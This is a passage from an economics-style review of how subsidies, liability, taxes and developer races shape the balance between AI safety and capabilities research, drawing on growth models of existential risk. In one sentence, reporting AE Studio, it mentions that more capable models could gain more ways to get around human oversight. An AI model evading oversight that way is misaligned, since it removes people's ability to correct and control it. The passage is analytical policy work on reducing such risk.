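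These figures assume that the protective knowledge stays useful, which may be too optimistic. A method for inspecting one kind of AI system may not help much with a stronger system that has a different design. If a tenth of the knowledge became useless each year after the funding ended, the gap ten years later would be about 17 instead of 5.8.

### Problems solved once and problems that keep coming back

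People who work on AI safety often discuss these costs as a tax. *Alignment tax*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the term, also called the "safety tax", as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with an unaligned one. The page credits Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, with distinguishing between getting developers to pay the tax, by persuasion or by agreement among them, and reducing it. Economists have also modeled the idea formally. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, developers divide their spending between safety, which determines the chance of disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete.

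Owen Cotton-Barratt examines how the tax changes as a technology becomes more powerful in *Safety tax functions* (2024). He imagines plotting the level of safety a dangerous technology needs against its capability. If someone can solve the problem once and for all, the line rises and then levels off. For example, builders who learned to use fire-resistant materials could use them in much larger buildings too. If the problem is ongoing, the line keeps rising, as in computer security, where new systems give attackers new ways in.

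Most problems are probably a mixture. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of sending messages over a noisy line, but they still make every message slightly longer. Particular security holes often have clean fixes, though new holes keep appearing.

This distinction matters most for protective research, where no customer will continue the work. If safety technology starts at a level of 1 and capabilities technology at 4, eight years of funding raise safety to 4.3. If the problem only ever needs a safety level of 4, the funder can then stop for good, even though capabilities will reach about 25 over the next ten years. If the required level rises in step with capabilities, the same programme leaves a large and growing shortfall. The 5.8 in the table could therefore correspond to a safe situation or a very dangerous one.

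Cotton-Barratt measures the tax as spending on safety divided by spending on capabilities, so a developer who gives safety a third of its research budget pays a tax of 50 percent. He expects the required tax to start small, because a weak technology can't do much damage, and to peak somewhere in the middle, while people are still working out how to make the technology safe. Eventually it should settle at the cost of applying what they have learned. He thinks the height of the peak probably matters most for whether developers can agree to pay. A tax that never rises above 0.1 percent should be fairly easy to arrange, but spending a thousand times as much on safety as on capabilities would take very serious coordination. A sudden or long-lasting peak also makes agreement harder.

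His measure includes the cost of using safety methods as well as discovering them, but a research subsidy pays only for discovery. If a safeguard makes a system slower or more expensive to run, the developer bears that cost for as long as it uses the safeguard, and a competitor that leaves it out has an advantage. Even a fully solved problem may therefore need a permanent rule to make sure everyone applies the solution.

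For AI, he thinks the peak will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. He bases this on judgement rather than data, and he doubts that anyone knows how hard the problem is. If he is right, a subsidy that ends on a fixed date could run out just before the most expensive period. Tying the subsidy's end to what safety methods can do would avoid this, provided people can measure that.

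### Is alignment the clean energy of AI?

AE Studio, a company with an alignment research team, makes the most direct comparison between alignment and renewable energy. In *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* (2025), it argues that governments should see alignment research as an investment in better products. Sustained research, public support and larger-scale production cut the cost of solar power, which people had dismissed for decades as an expensive luxury, from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. In many places solar and wind are now cheaper than fossil fuels, so buyers choose them even if they don't care about the climate. One of the essay's examples is Georgetown, a conservative city in Texas that switched to renewable electricity because wind and solar were cheaper and had more stable costs.

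The best evidence that something similar could happen in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Researchers developed it to make models less toxic and dangerous. Nearly all the leading companies now use it or a version with AI feedback, mainly because they couldn't compete otherwise, according to AE Studio.

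The essay also lists ten recent papers in which methods related to alignment improved performance. In one, researchers trained models to criticise wrong solutions instead of copying right ones. With about 50,000 examples and roughly an hour of training, these models did as well at mathematics as models trained on far more data. In another, a small model criticised other models' answers, and human judges preferred its comments to those of much larger models.

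AE Studio wants governments to build on this in three ways. They could give computing credits, grants or preference in contracts to companies that adopt the best alignment methods, without punishing those that don't. They could use large numbers of AI systems to do alignment research, which AE Studio considers worthwhile even if only about 1 percent of the results are useful. And they could require computing centres on federal land to reserve some capacity for alignment research that also helps capabilities. AE Studio also presents alignment to officials in Washington as a national asset.

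The solar comparison works well for safer designs that replace less safe ones. Solar panels and coal plants produce the same electricity, so cheaper panels take customers from coal. Human feedback, by contrast, is something developers add to a model they have already built to make it more useful. This makes it a good example of safety as part of the product. Its success shows that companies will pay for alignment methods that customers value, but it doesn't show that aligned systems will drive out unaligned ones.

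It also weakens the case for subsidising these methods, because companies already have a reason to pay for them. A subsidy makes more sense for research that is too early or too unusual to attract companies, and the essay calls for more support for neglected ideas. AE Studio accepts that methods like those in the ten papers are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems. It adds that improving today's capabilities can create new problems by giving models more ways to get around human oversight.

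In one of the two main objections to the essay, a commenter worried that AI companies would collect the subsidy by presenting capabilities work as safety work, and asked whether the government could tell the difference. The essay's examples suggest that this would be hard. By its own account, four of the ten papers mainly report better answers to mathematical or common-sense questions, or better planning. The proposal to reserve computing power for alignment work that also helps capabilities would spend public money on the work that is hardest to classify as one or the other.

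Besides wasting money, mislabelling could make the subsidy take longer to work or stop it from working at all. In the earlier case where readable systems start out a quarter as good as unreadable ones, the subsidy has to last eight years if every subsidised researcher really works on readable systems. If a quarter of them improve unreadable systems instead, it has to last 16. If half of them do, both kinds of system improve by 10 percent a year, so the gap never closes, however long the subsidy lasts.

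The other objection was about time. One commenter said that the argument depends on nobody building an unaligned superintelligence soon with current methods, an assumption the essay never defends. Another participant hoped there would be enough time but admitted they didn't know. The solar example is not very reassuring, because those cost reductions took about half a century. In the eight-year case, if dangerous systems arrived after four years, the gap would still be about 1.9 and the tipping point would be another four years away. Another reply was that the arrival date also depends on what people do.

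### When safety research borrows from capabilities research

In the model so far, each field advances only through its own research. But safety researchers often need the products of capabilities research. As Cotton-Barratt points out, some safety work may be possible only after systems reach a certain level of capability. AE Studio's plan to use AI systems as alignment researchers also depends on those systems being good enough.

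The results of the 2012 paper survive some borrowing, and in a footnote Acemoglu and colleagues give the exact limit. With borrowing, clean productivity follows the rule

A_c this period = (1 + γη_c s_c) × F(A_c, A_d last period)

F is the stock of knowledge that clean researchers can build on. It combines knowledge from their own field and from the dirty field, and it doubles if both double. The condition is that the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of knowledge is above 1 once the clean sector is far ahead. This elasticity is separate from ε, which describes what customers buy. If it is above 1, clean researchers can rely on their own knowledge even when the dirty field has stopped advancing. If it is below 1, their progress eventually stops without new knowledge from the dirty field.

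As a simple version of F, suppose that researchers working on safer AI designs build on A_c^0.9 × A_d^0.1, where A_c now stands for the safer designs and A_d for the less safe ones. The safer designs then improve a little every year even if nobody works on them, because some of the progress on the less safe designs carries over. Without a subsidy, the gap after 18 years is 5.8, compared with 106 in the original model, and it never goes above about 6.2. Waiting therefore does much less harm. A subsidy that starts at a gap of 4 has to last only six years instead of eight.

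This amount of borrowing still isn't enough by itself to shift research toward safer designs. The gap stops growing, but less safe designs remain more profitable to improve. If the borrowed share were 0.3 instead of 0.1, and attempts to improve safer designs succeeded twice as often, research would shift toward them after about seven years without a subsidy.

Donald (2025), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, reaches a similar conclusion about energy with a more general model. He finds that spillovers can prevent lock-in and remove the need for a massive policy intervention (a "big push") when clean technologies can catch up by using knowledge from other fields. In conference slides, Donald (2026) contrasts this with earlier models, in which a big push produces either a complete transition or none.

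Patent data suggest that some clean technologies borrow from dirty ones, mostly indirectly. *Knowledge spillovers between clean and dirty technologies* finds that fewer than a tenth of clean patents directly cite an earlier dirty patent, but nearly two thirds are linked to one through other patents. These figures come from a different industry, so they don't show how large the borrowed share is in AI.

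Borrowing slows the progress of safer designs once the subsidy has worked. After all the researchers have moved to safer designs, the less safe designs stop improving and there is nothing new to borrow. In the example with a borrowed share of 0.1, the elasticity between the two kinds of knowledge is exactly 1, so it just fails the condition in the footnote. Ten years after the subsidy ends, the safer designs are 3.4 times as good as the less safe ones, compared with 6.7 times if they had never depended on borrowing. Their progress keeps slowing and stops when they are about 6.2 times as good. The companies that make them would then have a reason to restart the research the subsidy was meant to end.

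## Growth models with a separate safety sector

In the 2012 climate model, research that only protects outsiders depends entirely on outside funding. The model doesn't show how much of this research a society would want to fund, or whether it would want more as it grew richer. Another group of growth models addresses both questions. In these models, a planner acting for everyone decides how many people work on raising consumption and how many work on keeping people alive. Under common assumptions, rising wealth alone leads the planner to shift research toward safety.

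### Why richer people want more safety

Charles Jones's *Life and Growth* (2013, journal version 2016) begins with a game of Russian roulette. Each generation can do research, which will probably raise its consumption a little but has a small chance of killing everyone in it. Whether people should keep doing research depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises, which economists describe with the curvature of utility, θ (theta). When a person's consumption doubles, the value to her of one more dollar falls by a factor of 2^θ, so at θ = 2 it falls to a quarter.

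Dying, on the other hand, costs a richer person at least as much as a poorer one. The value of a year of life, as a multiple of yearly consumption c, is

u(c)/(u′(c) × c) = ū × c^(θ−1) + 1/(1−θ)

Here u is the utility of living for a year, u′ is the value of a little more consumption, and ū is a constant that sets how good life is compared with death. Suppose that θ is 2 and that someone who consumes $20,000 a year values a year of life at $80,000. If her consumption doubled, she would value that year at $360,000. To raise her consumption by 2 percent, she would accept a chance of death of up to about 0.5 percent before the doubling, but only about 0.22 percent after it. These numbers come from putting simple values into the paper's equations and do not appear in the paper itself. As consumption keeps rising, eventually no likely gain is worth the danger, and research stops. If θ is below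 1, research can continue forever.

Jones then adds a second kind of research, which produces life-saving ideas such as vaccines, airbags and pollution scrubbers. Someone who buys an amount h of life-saving goods faces a death rate of h^(−b), so 1 percent more safety lowers her death rate by about b percent. As the economy grows, each life becomes more valuable, but there are also fewer deaths left to prevent. The first effect is stronger if

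θ > 1 + b

In that case the shares of scientists and workers in the consumption sector shrink toward zero. Consumption keeps growing, but at only 33 to 79 percent of its feasible rate for the values Jones tries. If θ is below 1 + b, research shifts away from safety.

Jones reports estimates of b between 0.10 and 0.29, so θ has to be above roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Many studies put θ above 1.5, but a few find values below 1. Direct evidence on the value of life is also divided. One survey of earlier studies found that it rises more slowly than income, while two studies that tracked it over time found it rising about twice as fast as income.

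The shift in American research toward health fits the first case. Health accounted for about 7 percent of American research and development spending in 1960 and about 25 percent in 2007. Medical equipment and drugs went from about 4 percent of American patents in 1963 to more than 13 percent in 1999. Jones cautions that health research may have followed health spending that rose for other reasons, and that the health sector includes cosmetic surgery but not safer highways.

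Unlike the 2012 model, this one has no tipping point. Scientists move between fields gradually, and the long-run split depends on θ and b rather than on which field started ahead. A temporary subsidy would therefore not change that split.

### When growth itself is dangerous

Leopold Aschenbrenner adapted Jones's model to catastrophes that could end human civilization. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), a draft that other authors usually date to 2020, consumption creates danger and safety goods reduce it. The hazard, meaning the probability of catastrophe per year if none has happened yet, is

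hazard = constant × C^a / H^b

where C is total consumption and H is the total amount of safety goods. Aschenbrenner uses totals rather than amounts per person because the danger of a nuclear winter, for example, depends on how many warheads exist in all. The difference a − b is the scale effect of risk. With his illustrative values of 0.4 for a and 0.3 for b, an economy that doubles both consumption and safety raises the hazard by about 7 percent.

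The chance of surviving depends on the hazard added up over time. A hazard of 0.1 percent a year leaves about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century, but if it stays at that level forever, catastrophe is certain. For humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely, the hazard has to fall toward zero quickly enough that the total stays finite. The table shows when this happens, where k is the long-run growth in output per person for each 1 percent of population growth, which Aschenbrenner puts between 0.5 and 2.

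| Strength of the danger from consumption | Fixed share of people in safety | Planner, θ at or below 1 | Planner, θ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a below b | Survival possible | Survival possible | Survival possible |
| a between b and (1 + k) × b | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain | Survival possible |
| a above (1 + k) × b | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |

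In the middle row, a society survives only if it keeps moving people into safety work as it grows richer. In the last row, even that isn't enough. Safety improves through new ideas, which in this model come from a growing population, but population growth also makes the economy larger and more dangerous. If b is 0.3, the last row applies once a passes a threshold between 0.45 and 0.9, depending on k.

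Nobody has measured a or b for existential risk. Aschenbrenner argues that a is probably larger than b, because technological danger seems to have grown over the past century even though the share of output spent on safety seems to have risen. However, he couldn't find good data on that spending. He also considers the last row surprisingly possible.

He also simulates the middle row, starting from a hazard of about 0.1 percent a year and an economy with about 95 percent of its workers in consumption. The hazard rises for several hundred years and then falls. He calls this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, on which pollution rises and then falls as a country gets richer. The chance of surviving from today onward is 19.3 percent, but that figure depends on his guess about today's hazard. On this path, growing wealth eventually moves scientists into safety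 research, but workers move into safety much earlier, so a planner initially gets more safety by using existing methods more widely.

In the simulation, faster growth raises the chance of survival if its gains last. If the population grows by 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent for 30 years, the hazard rises faster at first, but people become rich enough to care about safety sooner, and the chance of survival rises to 20.8 percent. If slower growth later cancels out the boom, the chance of survival falls slightly, because the economy has been larger and more dangerous for a while without any lasting gain in wealth.

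A participant in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion, pointed out that people worried about existential risk mostly want to devote a larger share of resources to safety without slowing growth. Under Aschenbrenner's equation, raising safety's share of workers from 5 to 10 percent would reduce consumption by about 5 percent and the hazard by about a fifth. This calculation isn't in his paper, and it depends on his illustrative values for a and b.

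A temporary subsidy for safety research can be worth paying for even if every researcher later goes back to other work. Survival depends on the hazard added up over all years, so lowering the hazard for a few decades improves the odds.

### One path of technology

Aschenbrenner later rewrote the paper with Philip Trammell, an economist then at Oxford. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) treats technology as a single number, A, that rises over time, and its model no longer has separate safety researchers.

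They first suppose that the hazard depends only on A. Faster progress then shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of A. If the whole path carries a cumulative hazard of 1, the chance of survival is e^(−1), or 37 percent. Moving along it twice as fast halves the cumulative hazard and raises the chance of survival to 61 percent. Faster progress doesn't help if the hazard never falls toward zero, because catastrophe is then certain at any speed.

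In the second step, a planner chooses a fraction x of feasible consumption to allow, so actual consumption is A × x. A lower x could represent a ban on a dangerous production process or money spent on detecting pandemics. In one version that fits the paper's assumptions, the hazard is proportional to A × x². If θ is 2 and technology becomes eight times as advanced, the planner eventually cuts x to a quarter of its earlier value. Consumption still doubles, and the hazard halves. Without the policy change, the hazard would have risen eightfold. (These figures are also calculated from the model and don't appear in the paper.) Wealth still makes people safer, but through changes in policy, so the model doesn't show whether researchers would move to safety.

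The philosopher David Thorstad had criticized the earlier paper. According to a *Summary* of his *High risk, low reward*, he considers it the best argument that humanity is passing through a temporary period of high risk, but objects that it treats consumption as the source of risks that plausibly come from technology. If consumption isn't the source, there is no strong reason to expect wealth to reduce the risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the new model, in which the hazard does rise with technology, withstands his criticism.

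Part of the objection still applies. Since x is consumption divided by A, a hazard of A × x² equals consumption squared divided by A. If people kept their consumption constant, better technology would make them safer, and a society could bring the hazard as close to zero as it liked by giving up enough consumption. That may be realistic for power stations, which a government can shut down, but it is less realistic for a technology that a small group could misuse after everyone else had given it up.

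Another objection to the earlier paper is that it needed the population to grow forever, which is doubtful. The new model lets technology advance at a given rate without any population growth. A further objection is that the earlier paper assumed a and b never change, even though future safety methods might work much better than today's. The new model's main example still has fixed exponents, but an appendix gives more general results that don't depend on them.

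Trammell and Aschenbrenner limit their claim to cases where all technologies accelerate together. They give an example in which the danger from technology grows, but safety measures improve on a schedule that faster progress doesn't affect. Speeding up technology can then reduce the chance of survival from above zero to zero. AI could be in this position if capabilities research sped up while safety research continued at its old pace. They also note that favouring protective technologies over dangerous ones, as Bostrom proposed, may reduce risk more than any change in overall speed.

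Risk can also come from making a discovery, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk, as opposed to the state risk of having dangerous technology around. Doing experiments sooner doesn't change the total transition risk if each experiment is equally dangerous whenever it takes place, but it adds risk if doing many at once makes each one more dangerous.

According to the abstract of the December 2025 version, the growth rate that minimizes total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". A passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that this rate stays positive as long as there is any state risk. It can still be lower than today's rate. Suppose that over the next stretch of technology, state risk adds up to 0.10 at today's speed and transition risk to 0.025, and that transition risk rises in proportion to speed. Total risk is then lowest at twice today's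 speed. If the two numbers are swapped, it is lowest at half today's speed.

### How much to spend on reducing AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones takes the development of AI as given and looks for the best level of safety spending. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per capita. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP through reduced economic activity in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent.

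In Jones's baseline case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. People value their own lives but not future generations. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years. If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, the best share is 8.3 percent. Jones also ran the model many times with randomly chosen values, including initial risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best share averaged above 8 percent of GDP, and in most runs it was at least 1 percent.

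Spending nothing is best when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. With the other baseline values unchanged, solving his equation shows that spending is not worthwhile below an initial risk of about 0.24 percent. At an initial risk of 1 percent, spending is not worthwhile if a year's GDP would remove less than about 15 percent of the removable risk.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumed effectiveness of the spending, since nobody knows what even a small amount would achieve. Jones therefore tries values ranging from almost no effect to the removal of almost all the removable risk. His percentages are shares of the whole economy and cover all efforts to reduce risk, so they can't be converted into a target share of AI research budgets.

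### From an ideal planner to real governments

All these results describe what a planner would do. Jones notes in *Life and Growth* that simple market versions of his model show the same trends. That is plausible for health, because a person who buys a drug or a safer car gets most of the benefit herself. As she grows richer, she spends more on such things, which gives the companies that sell them more reason to do research.

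Someone who pays to reduce existential risk protects everyone else as well. Aschenbrenner accepts that real societies are therefore unlikely to choose the best allocation. He defends the planner's allocation as a rough guide to what institutions will aim for over the very long run, and as a limit on what even perfect institutions could do for a public that puts little weight on the distant future.

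Jones's AI model can show how much this matters. Suppose his baseline economy consists of equally rich countries, and each government counts only the lives of its own residents. A country with a quarter of the population would spend about 1.5 percent of its GDP on safety if no other country spent anything. A country with less than about 24 percent of the population would spend nothing. Ten countries of equal size would therefore spend nothing, even though all of them would be better off if each spent 15.8 percent. Jones doesn't make this calculation, which comes from solving his model again with the benefits divided among countries. As countries grew richer, their governments would put a higher value on residents' lives and eventually start spending, but later than a planner would want.

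Richer customers still wouldn't pay AI companies to protect strangers, so wealth would shift research toward protective work only through politics. Richer voters would have to want more protection, and their governments would have to pay for it, make companies liable for the harm they cause, or agree with other governments to share the cost.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, conclude from a planner model that AI safety and alignment research is alarmingly underfunded. Their planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might refuse to develop the most powerful AI if the risk couldn't be eliminated. If real spending is far below what such a planner would choose, wealth alone hasn't produced the shift toward safety so far.

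The later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* allows for some bad policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state in its abstract that acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly enough or if speed itself is dangerous. Both conditions could hold for AI. In Aschenbrenner's original simulation, governments had several centuries to respond to rising wealth, and they would have far less time if AI capabilities advanced quickly.

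## Models with uncertain harms and competing developers

The clean and dirty model assumes that everyone knows which technology does the damage, and that there are many researchers, none of whom can affect the others much. Neither assumption fits AI very well. People disagree about which kinds of AI system are dangerous, and the few companies that build the most capable systems watch each other closely. Without these assumptions, more research should sometimes go into the harmful technology, and subsidizing the wrong developer can make a disaster more likely.

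### When nobody knows which technology is harmful

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) models two competing designs for a new technology, A and B. Some industries do better with A and others with B. Either design may turn out to be harmful, and people find out only by using it. The more industries use a design without trouble, the safer it probably is. Research and use happen in two rounds, so what people learn in the first can guide the second.

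If only A succeeds in the first round and then turns out to be harmful, moving research to B seems the obvious response. Gans shows that this is sometimes a mistake. Suppose each research success adds 10 to a design's value, and a harmful design does 15 of damage. After one success, A is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so nobody should use it. After a second success it would be worth 20 − 15 = 5. One success would bring B to 10, minus its expected damage. If B has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, that leaves 7, and most scientists should work on B. If the chance is 40 percent, only 4 is left, and most scientists should keep working on A even though its harm is certain. (The numbers are not from the paper. They come from putting simple values into Gans's condition, which puts the switch here at one third.)

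Gans calls this doubling down. The extra research makes A useful enough to be worth the harm, but no less harmful. For AI, this would be an argument for more capabilities research on the leading design, which is the opposite of what a safety subsidy is meant to achieve.

### Liability, taxes and bans

Gans compares four policies a government could adopt once it learns that A is harmful. Banning research on A is the worst, because firms go on using the existing version, which does more harm than good. Banning the use of A is better, but then nobody has a reason to improve it. A tax equal to the damage lets firms use A if it becomes good enough to be worth paying the tax. Liability, under which the makers and users of a design pay for any damage after it happens, always does at least as well as the tax.

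The advantage of liability comes from its effect on firms that use design B. Gans assumes that, for practical and political reasons, a government can tax only a harm that has already appeared. Firms that use B therefore pay no tax, even though B may also be harmful. Under liability, they take into account that they might have to pay later. Gans finds that if the government could tax each design for its expected harm, the tax could produce the best possible outcome, given a certain assumption about how research effort turns into success. Liability therefore ranks first largely because he assumes that governments can't tax harms before they appear.

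Doubling down works only if the harm is moderate. If A did 25 of damage instead of 15, even a second success wouldn't make it worth using, and Gans accepts that harm on this scale strengthens the case for bans. The damage also has to stay constant as A improves. If it doubled along with A's value, the improved design would be worth 20 − 30 = −10. More capable AI systems could plausibly do more damage when they fail or someone misuses them, so the assumption of constant damage is doubtful for AI.

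Irreversible harm causes further problems. In the model, every industry can drop a harmful design after the first round at no cost, so it can safely learn by trying one. In reality, a catastrophic first failure could prevent a second round. Liability is also weak against very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. For example, a company worth $100 billion that has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage imposes an expected cost of $100 billion on the world but expects to pay only $1 billion. Gans caps the penalty in his model, but a design that has succeeded twice is always valuable enough there to cover its damage in full.

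### The case for slow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) uses assumptions that fit irreversible harm better. In the model, a new technology raises economic growth but may cause a disaster. The damage grows with the technology's power, and some industries that have adopted it can't switch back to the old one. Each year without a disaster gives people more reason to think that none is coming. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the industries where it could do the least damage.

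In their illustration, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent. If it is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the industries using the new technology can't switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8 percent. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year. If the new one grows by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it grows by 3.8 percent, almost 60 years. The faster technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage also grows faster, and because a short delay gives up little compared with the very large gains still to come.

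Without intervention, firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Suppose a disaster in one industry would cause yearly damage worth four times output, and firms would bear half of it. With the paper's illustrative values, its tax formula gives a starting tax of about 71 percent of output at the lower growth rate. At the higher rate, the tax is 500 percent, which is practically a ban.

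A tax at the same rate for every industry can't change the order in which industries adopt the technology. If the industries that endanger others most face little danger themselves, they will still adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which industries with low potential damage choose when to adopt and the rest have to wait until a set date.

The two papers reach different conclusions about speed partly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of AI's dangers. People learn little by waiting if only widespread use reveals the dangers, but waiting is worth more if they come to light with time or through testing. Gans agrees that the possibility of learning in the laboratory is a reason for caution, and for research to find harms before anyone uses the technology.

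Acemoglu and Lensman take the growth of each technology as given, so their model doesn't show which technology researchers would choose to work on. In a directed technical change model, slower adoption would shrink the market for the new technology, so rules about its use could redirect research without a subsidy.

### Why markets choose poor directions even without harm

Markets can misdirect researchers even when no technology harms anyone. One reason, which Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) identified and Gans describes, is that researchers choose a field by its average reward, whereas society benefits from what one more researcher adds.

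Suppose a success in either of two fields is worth 100. Ten teams in a popular field have a 50 percent chance of success between them, and an eleventh would raise it to 52 percent. If the teams share the reward equally, the eleventh can expect to earn about 4.7, even though it adds only 2 in expected value. In an empty field, the same team would have a 4 percent chance of success, so it could expect to earn 4, the same amount it adds. It therefore joins the popular field, although society would gain 2 more if it chose the empty one.

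Bryan and Lemus (2017) give another reason. As Gans explains, they show that too many scientists pursue "quick wins" because being first is valuable, and that scientists may undervalue a field whose discoveries would lead to many more. Gans also cites a model by Acemoglu in which researchers neglect some technologies that can't be sold until tastes change, because they may not profit from them even then. AI designs that customers would want only after a serious accident could be neglected for the same reason.

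These problems can arise within safety research as well as between safety and capabilities. A subsidy that pays equally for all safety research might still leave too many people on fashionable problems and too few on slow, basic ones. A funder may have to choose which lines of work to subsidize, which requires much more knowledge than paying a flat rate.

### What business customers will pay for

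Businesses that build on a provider's AI model have reason to pay extra for a safer one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* uses the example of a travel agency whose chatbot might give a traveller wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency can also train the model further itself.

The provider may still invest too little in safety training. The training helps every agency at once, but the provider negotiates a separate fee with each and keeps only part of the benefit. The agencies as a group may be willing to pay for more training, but they cannot do so jointly when each negotiates separately.

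A subsidy may also replace private spending instead of adding to it. In the economic model, each agency tops up the provider's safety training until the total reaches the most profitable level. If that level is 100 units and the provider supplies 60, the agency adds 40. If a subsidy persuades the provider to supply 80, the agency adds only 20, and the AI model is no safer than before. To raise the total, the government would have to get the provider to supply more than 100 units, at which point the agencies add nothing, or subsidise the agencies' own training.

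Minimum safety standards also work in the model, but very strict ones can make agencies give up on AI or drive the provider out of the market. The model covers everyday errors and leaves out catastrophic risks, so it describes safety that customers value as part of the product and doesn't show that they would pay to protect anyone else.

### Which developer to subsidise

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies the effects of making computing power cheaper for competing AI developers. It uses the safety-tax model mentioned earlier, in which developers divide their resources between safety and performance. The results depend heavily on θ, which here measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. For example, θ is 2 if 1 percent more performance lowers the odds of a safe outcome by about 2 percent when safety spending is unchanged.

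When the developers are identical, cheaper computing power for all of them makes a disaster less likely only if θ is below a certain level. That level is 1 if safety and performance respond equally to extra computing power. Suppose a developer has odds of 9 to 1 of avoiding a disaster and then doubles its computing power for both purposes. If safety and performance each rise with the square root of computing power, its odds improve to about 10.7 to 1 when θ is 0.5. When θ is 2, they fall to about 6.4 to 1, even though the developer now spends twice as much computing power on safety. (This example comes from putting simple values into the paper's equations.)

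If the government can help only one developer, it has to consider how the other will react. When θ is fairly high, helping the more productive developer is usually better, because a bigger lead takes some pressure off that developer and lets it spend more on safety. Helping the laggard narrows the gap and encourages both to skimp on safety. When θ is low, both are already willing to invest in safety, but a bigger lead would push the laggard to skimp on it. Helping the laggard is then better if either developer could cause a disaster. If only the winner could cause one, helping the leader is better unless improving performance makes safety much easier. When θ is very high, a modest subsidy to any developer does harm.

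In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified AI race, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This gives some support to the concern that laggards take more risks, but it doesn't show whether a subsidy would make them more careful.

Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the developer that cares most about safety is reliably better only under two conditions. That developer must think safety is far harder to achieve than its rival does, and the winner must be the only one able to cause a disaster. If their beliefs about the difficulty differ only somewhat, the subsidy can backfire. If the developer is more careful because it thinks a disaster would be worse, it is often safer to subsidise its rival, because the rival would cut more corners if it fell behind.

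In the model, a large enough subsidy to any one developer makes a safe outcome almost certain. The others can hardly compete, so the subsidised developer no longer needs to hurry. A smaller subsidy to the same developer can make a disaster more likely, so a government that starts small and plans to increase the payment later might do harm in the meantime. The result for large subsidies assumes that developers value performance only as a way to win. A developer that wanted powerful AI for its own sake might keep rushing even without serious rivals.

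Jensen and colleagues solved the model for many combinations of values and checked that each pattern held, but they didn't prove these results mathematically. Their subsidy differs from the one in the clean and dirty model because a developer can use cheap computing power for anything. They suggest that future work look at discounts that depend on a commitment to safety, which would be closer to a subsidy for safety research.

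### How a prize for speed weakens a safety subsidy

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much faster companies develop AI when they compete than when they follow a common rule. His model covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capabilities research, while safety research gets 5 percent. A company that reaches that endpoint earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys what all three hoped to gain. Going more slowly gives safety knowledge time to build up.

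Companies that compete are willing to slow down by another month only if this would lower the cumulative hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With Gan's values, the threshold is about 0.083. If the companies decided together, they would slow down whenever another month lowered the hazard by more than r, which is 0.0025.

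The first term, N × r, is larger than r because each company bears only a third of the hazard it adds. The second term, which accounts for 0.075 of the 0.083, is the prize a company can win from its rivals by going faster.

| | Share of computing power spent on capabilities research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 53% |
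| Three companies, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| One of three slows to 0.06%, and the others respond | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| All three follow a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

With all three racing, the period takes 18 months. Under the common rule it takes 69.

Gan's model also suggests that a safety subsidy would achieve less than expected if companies could still race. When all companies have to use 25 percent of their computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, they raise capabilities research from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, it would be about 4 percent. If safety research becomes more productive instead, the companies offset roughly a quarter to a third of the gain by going faster.

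The 75 percent figure is probably too high for a real company, since it leaves no computing power for customers. The model doesn't count income from customers, so companies in it lose nothing by abandoning them. The general point is more plausible. Better safety makes speed less dangerous, so companies that gain from speed will use some of that extra safety to go faster.

The same reasoning applies to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan concludes that its audits could lower the risk by increasing safety effort, but that the accord wouldn't slow the race. In his model, companies would slow down if they all published every capabilities finding immediately, because none could then get ahead. In practice, foreign rivals could also read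 those findings.

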